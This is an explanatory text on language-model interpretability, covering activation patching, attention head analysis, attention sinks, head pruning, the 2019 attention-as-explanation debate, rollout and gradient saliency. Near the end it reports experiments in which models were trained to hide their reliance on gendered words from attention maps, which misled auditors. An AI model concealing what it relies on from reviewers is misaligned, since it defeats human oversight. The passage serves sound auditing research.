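Repeating this for each layer and token shows where the information is. At the embeddings, replacing "key" with "keys" recreates the source run, so the effect is 1. After the last layer, the state at "key" can no longer influence the next word, so the effect is 0. At "cabinet", the effect rises from 0 to 1, because the model predicts the next word from the state there. The layers where the effect shifts from "key" to "cabinet" are the ones in which the model transfers the subject's number.

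Erasure tests whether the output suffers without a property, while patching tests whether a particular state is enough to produce the other output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* draws this distinction and describes a version that combines patching with a probe. Instead of the whole state, researchers copy only the part that lies along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + \frac{w \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

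If the verb changes, the information the probe found is enough to change it. Patching a whole state cannot show this, because the state also contains everything else that differs between the two sentences, so the sentences should differ as little as possible.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested models with up to six billion parameters and found that changing how the effect is measured or how the prompt is altered could change the conclusions. It recommends swapping in similar words, as in the example, rather than adding noise to the embeddings, and gives tentative evidence that some alterations make the model behave abnormally. Patching a whole hidden state does not show which attention head or feed-forward block passed the information on. Path patching narrows this down by changing only the connection between two components.

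### Backup mechanisms and hidden effects

If disabling part of a model has only a small effect, the result is hard to interpret, because other parts may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes experiments in which disabling one attention layer caused another to contribute more. Suppose one layer normally adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a later one adds 1. If disabling the first makes the second add 3.5, the total drops only from 4 to 3.5, and the first layer seems almost irrelevant even though it normally contributes most of the score. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training, cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also occurs in models trained without it.

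A model's later layers can rebuild information erased from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. The later layers had evidently rebuilt most of the information from what was left, including the hidden states of other words. A small change in the output after such an erasure is therefore poor evidence that BERT does not need part of speech.

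Patching one component at a time can also miss combined effects. If the output changes only when two hidden states change together, patching either one alone has no effect. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much this could matter in an idealised case where the connections between components are linear. A cubic formula in two variables, $x$ and $y$, has ten terms, and patching one site at a time cannot detect the three that combine the variables ($xy$, $x^2y$ and $xy^2$), or 30% of the terms. With five variables, the figure rises to 71.4%. Real models have nonlinear connections, so these percentages do not carry over directly, but patching several sites together is a sensible check.

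### Probing against intervention in recent models

Most of the experiments on erasure used BERT. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) compared a probe with interventions in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a decoder-only model that follows instructions. The probe predicts whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a long list. They ranked these features by how closely they match the probe's direction, and again by their importance to the model's answer. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their features, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

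Removing the features that appeared in both rankings changed Gemma's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. Removing the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's own prediction. The probe had thus found some information that Gemma uses and much that it does not, and the probe's weights alone did not distinguish the two.

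Probes can also reach nearly the same accuracy with different directions. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compares two ways of classifying three types of error that Llama-3.1-8B makes on medical questions. A trained probe reached 51.2% accuracy and a method based on contrasts between examples reached 51.5%, compared with about 34% for random labels. But the cosine between their directions was only 0.23 to 0.54, where 1 means the same direction, so accuracy does not show which direction to change.

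A failed intervention can also mislead. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in large language models, found that pushing hidden states along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, while patching whole states had an effect at particular layers. With only the first experiment, it would have seemed that the model did not use the information at those layers.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests probes in a case where the right answer is known. Earlier work had found a direction in Llama-2-7B that changes the birth year the model gives for a person, so if a new probe for birth year fails to do the same, the probe must be at fault. The probes that failed tended to be trained without a penalty on large weights. Such probes can pick out features that predict the year well but have little influence on the model's answer.

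## What individual attention heads attend to

Attention analysis can begin without a probe, because a model computes attention weights whenever it processes text. An attention map is a table of one attention head's weights for one sentence. BERT produces 144 of these maps per sentence. Here is an invented map for "She ate the soup", without the CLS token for simplicity.

| Token being updated | She | ate | the | soup | SEP |
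|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| ate | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| the | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| soup | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| SEP | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Each row shows where one token takes information from, and the softmax makes the row add up to 1. The head updates "soup" mainly with the value vector of "ate". Columns have no fixed total. The SEP column adds up to 3.45, or 69% of all the attention in the map, and would appear as a dark vertical stripe in a plot. The example imitates a head in BERT's eighth layer that Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues describe in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019). In that head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to SEP.

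### Heads that match grammatical relations

Clark and colleagues scored every head as if it were an already trained classifier. For each word, the head's prediction is the other word with the largest weight, excluding CLS and SEP. A head's accuracy on direct objects is the share of direct objects for which this prediction is the right verb. In the invented map, "soup" counts as correct. "She" would also count as correct for the relation between subject and verb, although its weight on "ate" is only 0.10, because the score depends only on which weight is largest.

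An attention head can score high accuracy on a grammatical relation without any sensitivity to grammar, because some relations nearly always link words at the same distance. In "She gave up", for example, the particle "up" comes right after its verb. Guessing the previous word finds the verb for 91.4% of the particles in the Wall Street Journal articles that the researchers used, so a head that always attended to the previous token would score well. They therefore compared the best head for each relation with the best fixed offset, a rule such as "choose the word two places to the left".

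| Relation | Best head (%) | Best fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Particle and verb | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Two nouns in a compound | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The heads for determiners and direct objects beat the rule by more than 40 points. The head for compound nouns scores 70.4%, no better than the rule. No single head does well on all relations combined.

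One head also links expressions, often far apart, that refer to the same person or thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest mention, 52% for choosing the nearest one with the same main word, and 69% for a system of four hand-written rules.

To find out how much the heads contain jointly, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the attention weights instead of the hidden states. The probability that word $j$ depends on word $i$ is

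$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\, a^{(k)}_{ij} + u_k\, a^{(k)}_{ji}\Big)$$

where $a^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $k$, and the probe learns $w_k$ and $u_k$. It found the right word 61% of the time. When the probe could also adjust the weighting of the heads to the words involved, using GloVe vectors, accuracy rose to 77%. Some of that comes from the words, since a small network with only GloVe vectors and the distance between words reached 58%. With attention weights from a largely untrained BERT, the same probe managed just 30%.

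Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, looked for a single head that parses whole sentences. They used BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and RoBERTa, a variant trained longer on more data. For each head, they computed the maximum spanning tree, the tree that connects all the words with the highest total attention. The best trees were only slightly better than a chain linking each word to the next, even though the method was given the correct root word of each sentence and the chain was not.

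Individual relations again gave better results. The best BERT head found 86.4% of direct objects, compared with 40.5% for the best offset and 12.9% for the best head in a copy with random weights. The random copy is a control for luck, since the best of hundreds of heads could score well by chance. Htut and colleagues conclude that attention weights may reveal little of the syntax BERT has learned. The 77% result suggests, more narrowly, that the information is spread over many heads and that collecting it takes a trained probe.

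### Patterns that have little to do with grammar

Most of BERT's attention follows simpler patterns. In 1,000 Wikipedia passages, four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token and five gave more than half to the next one. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no token received more than about 10%. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to SEP, which occurs only twice in a passage of up to 128 tokens.

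Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted attention maps into five types: vertical stripes (almost entirely from attention to the special tokens CLS and SEP), diagonals (attention to neighbouring tokens), a mixture of the two, blocks in which each of two sentences attends to itself, and maps with no fixed pattern. They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained an image classifier to label the rest. Between 32 and 61% of the maps had no fixed pattern, depending on the task for which they had fine-tuned BERT. They treated this as an upper limit on the share of heads that could reflect grammar or meaning beyond neighbouring words and separators. When they searched for heads that link verbs to subjects, the candidates were diagonal heads, since English subjects often stand next to their verbs.

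### Attention as a way to do nothing

SEP carries almost no meaning, so its share of attention needs an explanation. Clark and colleagues propose that attention to SEP is a "no-op", a computing term for an instruction that does nothing. A head's weights have to add up to 1 even when the sentence contains nothing relevant to the head, and putting the weight on a token with a very short value vector leaves the hidden state almost unchanged. Another possibility is that SEP collects information about the whole passage for other heads to use, but then SEP itself should attend to many words. They found that in the heads concerned it gives over 90% of its attention to itself and the other SEP.

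Several observations fit this account. The direct-object head attends to SEP when the word is not an object. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to SEP have very little effect on BERT's training loss. Kobayashi and colleagues found that SEP's value vectors tend to be short where its weights are high, which limits how much this attention adds to a head's output. A dark stripe at SEP in an attention map can therefore mark where a head is inactive.

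Decoder-only models do something similar with the first token, which is often a special token that marks the beginning of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines sinks as tokens that receive very high attention but carry very little information. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token receives 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that the share of heads giving the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 rose from 46% in the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to 78% in the one with 405 billion.

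The first token is convenient because it is the only one that every token can attend to, and it is easy to recognise because it can attend only to itself. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the first attention layer already separates first tokens from all others, and that a small set of neurons then makes the first token's hidden-state vector unusually long. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors, by contrast, are much shorter than those of other tokens.

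Barbero and colleagues show the no-op in a first-layer head of Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the first token, whose value vector is the shortest, so the head adds little to the model's representation.

They also propose that models need so many inactive heads to limit how much the attention layers mix the tokens' vectors, because too much mixing makes the vectors alike. In Gemma 7B, replacing "greatest" with "best" disturbed the other tokens' hidden states much more when the researchers removed the beginning token. Longer texts allow more mixing, and small models that they trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many.

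### What causes sinks, and whether a model needs them

Removing an attention sink from a trained model can greatly increase its loss. One of Barbero and colleagues' small models had always seen the same special token at the start of its training texts. Without that token, the sink vanished and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. This model had come to depend heavily on its sink, but a model with a different design might never have needed one.

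In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that softmax models need an attention sink for some tasks. In his task, a model has to output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. If the model puts noticeable weight on ordinary tokens at a position without a trigger, their value vectors must be close to zero to keep the output close to zero, but then they cannot supply the average when the trigger appears. As the error approaches zero, a single-layer model therefore has to put nearly all its weight on the first token at every position without a trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. If the model replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, the weights need not add up to 1 and the sink is unnecessary.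 The proof concerns simplified models that consist only of attention, although the task resembles what the apostrophe head does.

Evidence from larger models comes from Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They gave each head a separate way to switch itself off. If $Y$ is the output of the attention heads and $X$ the hidden states that enter the layer, the gated output is

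$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

where $W$ is learned, $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The model also predicted text better, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. When the researchers restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could no longer close, the share stayed at 45.1%. This comparison is strong support for the no-op account, because the two gates differ mainly in whether they can silence a head.

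A simpler change, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023, adds a constant to the softmax denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score before the softmax. If all the scores are very negative, all the weights approach zero. In a theoretical model, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found that ordinary softmax forces heads to attend to irrelevant tokens when no token is relevant, and that this version reduces the weights on those tokens.

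The mechanism that produces a sink differs between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink to three interacting components: a learned constant in the queries, the first feed-forward block's treatment of position, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of them weakens, removes or moves the sink, but other models that lack one of these components still have sinks. Sinks also tend to coincide with massive activations, which are extremely large entries in a few tokens' hidden states. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) that design changes can suppress either one without suppressing the other or making the model worse at predicting text.

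*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) presents a method for reducing the impact of sinks in models that already have them, with or without further training. It reports better results than adding gates to Qwen3 models during fine-tuning. Some trained models depend less on their sinks than Barbero and colleagues' did. In diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps, the sinks move from step to step. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), masking the strongest ones does little harm.

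### Removing heads

A head can have an interpretable attention pattern without being important to the model's performance. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads in BERT that link a word to the participants in the situation it describes, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either head, by giving every token the same attention weight, did not lower accuracy on any of the seven language tasks they tested. Disabling certain other heads raised accuracy by up to 1.2 points. The two heads might still help with BERT's original task of filling in blanks, which the experiment did not test.

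Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found a closer match between a head's attention pattern and its importance in translation models. Of the 48 heads in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, some attended to neighbouring words, others to grammatically related words, and one in the first layer to the rarest words in the sentence. To remove heads, the researchers multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. In an English–Russian model, removing 38 heads lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. Heads with recognisable roles were removed last, and a model with 17 heads left still had all the roles.

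This result is harder to interpret because the model continued training during pruning, so the remaining heads could take over the functions of those removed. As pruning went on, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. The experiment therefore shows which functions a translation model needs more clearly than it shows what each original head contributed.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a large translation model without retraining it. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference when removed individually, and in half of those cases the translations improved. Most layers also worked about as well with just their best head, but translation quality fell by 13.6 BLEU points when only one head was kept in the last layer connecting the encoder to the decoder, which writes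 the translation.

They then removed heads from the whole model, starting with the least important. Their measure of importance is

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\xi_h$ multiplies the output of head $h$, so that 1 leaves the head alone and 0 removes it. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% without a noticeable effect, but performance dropped sharply after that. If the heads that seem dispensable one at a time really did nothing, removing most of them together would be harmless. Many evidently back each other up, as in *The Hydra Effect*. Sink heads are natural candidates for pruning, but *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a model may need its first token even if it can spare many of the heads that attend to it.

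### Induction heads

Researchers identified the attention pattern of induction heads, worked out the mechanism behind it, and tested that mechanism by intervention. If the name "Lena Voss" occurs early in a text and "Lena" appears again later, an induction head at the second "Lena" attends to "Voss", the token that followed the first "Lena", and raises the probability that "Voss" comes next.

Elhage and colleagues worked out how this happens in small models with two layers of attention and no feed-forward blocks. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies information about it, so the hidden state at "Voss" records that "Lena" came before. In the second layer, the query from the new "Lena" matches the key at "Voss", which contains this record. The value vector at "Voss" then carries information about that token to the new "Lena". The process also works on repeated sequences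 of random tokens, so it does not depend on memorised phrases.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) tested whether induction heads help models use earlier text, which it measured by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. This ability improves abruptly during training, at about the time induction heads form. One-layer models normally cannot form these heads, because the mechanism takes two steps, and they do not show the abrupt improvement. Changing the design so that each key could include information from the previous token made the improvement appear in one-layer models too. Removing induction heads from small trained models greatly reduced the models' ability to use earlier text. For large models, the paper's evidence is mostly correlational.

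## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

The explanation of induction heads started from an attention pattern but took much more work. Many researchers and developers have instead simply shaded each word of a text according to its attention weight and treated the darkest words as the reasons for the model's output.

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches how the model reached its output. A picture that shades words by their attention weights can be plausible, faithful, both or neither. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative and the shading falls on "waste". The picture is plausible, but it is not faithful if the model mostly relied on the review's length. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should evaluate the two properties separately. They also want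 researchers to measure faithfulness by degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be too high for any method to meet.

### The 2019 dispute

The dispute over attention began with models simpler than transformers. Most were recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and update a hidden state at each word, so the state for one word can depend on all the others. A single attention layer gives each hidden state $h_t$ a weight $\alpha_t$, and the output layer uses only the weighted average:

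$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ contains the output layer's learned weights. There is one attention weight per word, which makes the shading easy to draw.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed that if attention weights faithfully explain a model's output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both conditions on seven text classification datasets, four question-answering tasks and one task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

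For the first condition, they compared the weights with the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and with the leave-one-out score, which is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Where the table gives two figures, there is one for each class.

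| Dataset, from Jain and Wallace | Recurrent, gradient | Recurrent, leave-one-out | No mixing, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

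The last column is for a model that transforms each word separately before the attention layer. Its attention weights agree with the gradients much better, which suggests that the disagreement arises because the recurrent network mixes words, not because of the attention layer. Unimportant words add noise to this kind of comparison, but noise is unlikely to be the whole reason, because on all but one dataset gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other much better than either did with the recurrent models' attention.

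For the second condition, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. The output often changed very little, even when one word had a large weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). In one film review, the model attended to "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative. The search found weights that shifted attention to "was" and produced the same score. There were exceptions, such as when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes. Shuffling then changed the output a great deal, probably because a few words in the notes were decisive.

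Two such different attention patterns can produce the same score if the recurrent network has spread the effect of "waste" to nearby hidden states. Suppose $\theta \cdot h$ is −4.6 for both "waste" and "was" (an invented figure). The formula then gives $\sigma(-4.6) = 0.01$ when all the weight is on either word.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the hidden states by importance, regardless of which words the information in those states came from. In classifiers that predict a question's topic or a review's rating, they set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and ran the output layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted average of the hidden states would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

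In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but the predicted class stayed the same more than 85% of the time. This could be because several sentences pointed to the same class, so Serrano and Smith also removed hidden states one after another until the class changed. A good ranking should change the class after few removals. They compared the order given by the attention weights with one given by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. For every model that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, in line with Jain and Wallace's results.

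### What another set of weights proves

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the correlation results but reject the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace replaced these weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

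Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the classification tasks. In one, they trained the models with equal weights for all words. This lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but by less than 0.01 for the two news-related datasets. They argue that when a model does just as well without attention, its weights are poor evidence for or against the claim that attention explains a model's output, so they dropped both datasets.

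Another test was to train eight models from different random starting points, to see how much attention weights vary from that alone. For records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that the very different weights found by Jain and Wallace's search seem less remarkable. For short film reviews, the weights were surprisingly stable.

They also trained complete new models to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. The loss for each text was

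$$\text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention weights}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on changing the weights. This worked on all four remaining datasets. On a scale where the largest possible difference between two sets of weights is 0.69, the new models differed from the originals by more than 0.4 on average, with F1 scores within 0.01 of the originals'. The weights were still less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found by treating each text separately.

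Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights are useful to another model. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation, and fixed its attention weights in advance. The table shows the classifier's F1 scores for different sources of weights.

| Source of the weights, from Wiegreffe and Pinter | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews (SST) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
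| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights worked better in the simple classifier than the weights the classifier learned for itself. The imitating model's weights were mostly much worse, and on both review datasets they were worse than equal weights. The trained weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. This does not establish that the weights are faithful, since a word can be useful to a simple classifier even if the recurrent network did not rely on it.

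The two sides disagree partly because they expect different things from an explanation. If the weights are a record of one step in the computation, the record is correct even if other weights would give the same result, just as a receipt that lists 3 and 7 is correct even though 5 and 5 also add up to 10. If the shading is supposed to mean that the review counted as negative *because* the model attended to "waste", the alternative weights are a problem, because the model could have attended to "was" and given the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede this and warn against reading attention weights as the one true account of how a model links input to output, but they maintain that the weights can be one plausible explanation among several.

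Later work showed that attention weights can also mislead people about what a model relies on. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes experiments by Danish Pruthi and colleagues on models whose predictions depended heavily on gendered words such as pronouns. Pruthi and colleagues trained the models to give those words little attention. The models still used the words, but the words no longer stood out in the attention maps, and people who looked at the maps wrongly concluded that the models were unbiased. This is a strong reason not to use attention maps to audit a model, especially if its developer has an interest in the result.

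### Mixed states and unequal vectors in transformers

Each layer of a transformer mixes information from different words again. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each of BERT's hidden states. After the first layer, the median share of a token's own input in its hidden state was 30.6%. It fell to 14.4% by layer 6 and 10.7% by the last layer, where some other token contributed more for 30% of tokens. A large weight on "keys" in a late layer therefore falls on a mixture of words. The label "keys" still carries some information, since Brunner and colleagues could use a trained linear map to match 93% of the last layer's hidden states to the right input token.

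A token with a smaller attention weight can also contribute more to a head's output if its value vector is long enough. For example, if a head gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens whose value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5, their contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5.

The measure that Kobayashi and colleagues applied to BERT's separator corrects for this. If $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector after the head's last matrix has brought it back to full length, the contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ is

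$$\lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert$$

To analyze several heads together, the method adds the weighted vectors from the same token before measuring the length. In BERT, the lengths within a head typically vary by about 22% around their average. The correction matters most for the separator token, where weight and length have a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words.

They also tested the measure on a German–English translation model, where attention should show which German word corresponds to which English one. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, measured against human alignments. Choosing the word with the longest weighted vector lowered it to 25.0%. Two programs designed for word alignment had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Agreement with human alignments is closer to a test of plausibility than of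 faithfulness, but the result shows that some of the alignment information was missing from the raw weights.

The measure still leaves out the vectors' directions, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions each count as large contributions even though they cancel. It also describes only one attention layer at a time.

### When many sets of weights give the same output

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative attention weights. Brunner and colleagues proved that such weights must exist in a transformer whenever the text is long enough. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely.

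Take three tokens whose value vectors consist of a single number each: 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. In general, a head adds up $d_s$ value vectors, one per token, and each has $d_v$ entries. The output fixes at most $d_v$ combinations of the weights, and the requirement that they add up to 1 fixes one more. This leaves at least

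$$d_s - d_v - 1$$

directions in which the weights can change without any effect on the output. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions leaves them positive.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect, and call the rest effective attention. In the example, the effective attention for both sets of weights is 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These numbers also give an output of 2, but they do not add up to 1, and in other cases effective attention includes negative numbers. When Brunner and colleagues applied the method to BERT, the peak of attention on the separator in the middle layers disappeared, as it did with Kobayashi and colleagues' measure.

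Effective attention is not easy to interpret either. In the example, the first set of weights is largest for the second token, while effective attention is largest for the third, whose value is the largest. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights still add up to 1, which gives each token one third in this example. In BERT, effective attention is the same as ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens.

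The proof allows any weights that are positive and add up to 1. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that the head could have computed the weights from its queries and keys. Alternative weights that the model could never produce reveal little about the weights it did produce, which is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to Jain and Wallace.

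### Following attention through the layers

The methods so far correct the weights within one layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, try to trace attention back through all the layers to the input tokens. Their simpler method, attention rollout, first averages the weights over all the heads in a layer. Each hidden state also carries over its own previous value, so the method mixes the averaged weights $W_l$ equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for a token that keeps only its own state. It then multiplies the results:

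$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$$

Suppose a model with two layers reads a text of two tokens. In both layers, the first token attends only to itself, and the second gives 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to itself. Rollout averages these weights with the identity matrix, which changes the second token's weights to 0.3 and 0.7. Information from the first token can reach the second token's final state by two routes. It can move to the second token's position in the second layer, which contributes 0.3, or move there in the first layer and stay, which contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Rollout adds the two and gives the first token a share of 0.51.

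Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow from each input token to the final state. For long texts, it takes far more computation than their first method.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. It compared their scores, and the last layer's raw attention weights, with how much the output changed when each word was replaced with an unknown-word token. The rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a compressed version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, with input gradients as the reference, the correlations were only 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The strong results for rollout and flow on a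 small model and a grammatical task therefore did not carry over to the pretrained model, although the test on that model covered only 100 texts.

Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, and averaging the heads hides their different functions. In decoder-only models, rollout also favours the first tokens, because every later token can attend to them. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises the original evaluation for comparing rollout and flow only with raw attention, and proposes a method that combines attention with gradients. Researchers still use rollout, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) describes what rollout measures as propagation under the method's assumptions, not as the actual change in the hidden states.

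### Gradients instead of attention

Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that attention may be the wrong place to start if the goal is to find the input words that mattered most. They observe that this is the goal of most papers in the dispute, and that the people who need the answer are usually developers, who care more about faithfulness than plausibility. Saliency methods, which score each input word by its effect on the output, were invented for this purpose.

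The simplest score is the length of the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to a word's embedding $x_i$. It measures sensitivity, which is how much a small change in the word would alter the output. To estimate how much the word itself contributed, researchers take the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

Both scores fail when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output equals the input up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. For an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the input seems irrelevant. Yet setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

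Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, solves this problem by averaging the gradients along a straight path from a baseline $b$ to the actual input. The baseline stands for the absence of information, and for text it can be a row of zeros or of mask tokens. With $m$ steps along the path, the score of word $i$ is

$$(x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\Big(b + \frac{k}{m}(x-b)\Big)$$

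In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full difference in output. In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline. This property is called completeness.

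Other saliency methods delete a word and measure how the output changes, or pass the output score backwards through the network and divide it among the inputs at each layer. Bastings and Filippova argue mainly that nearly all these methods account for the entire path from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe one step, by which point the model has already mixed information from different words. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the model, so convenience is hardly a reason to prefer attention. They also find it odd that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients instead of simply using the gradients.

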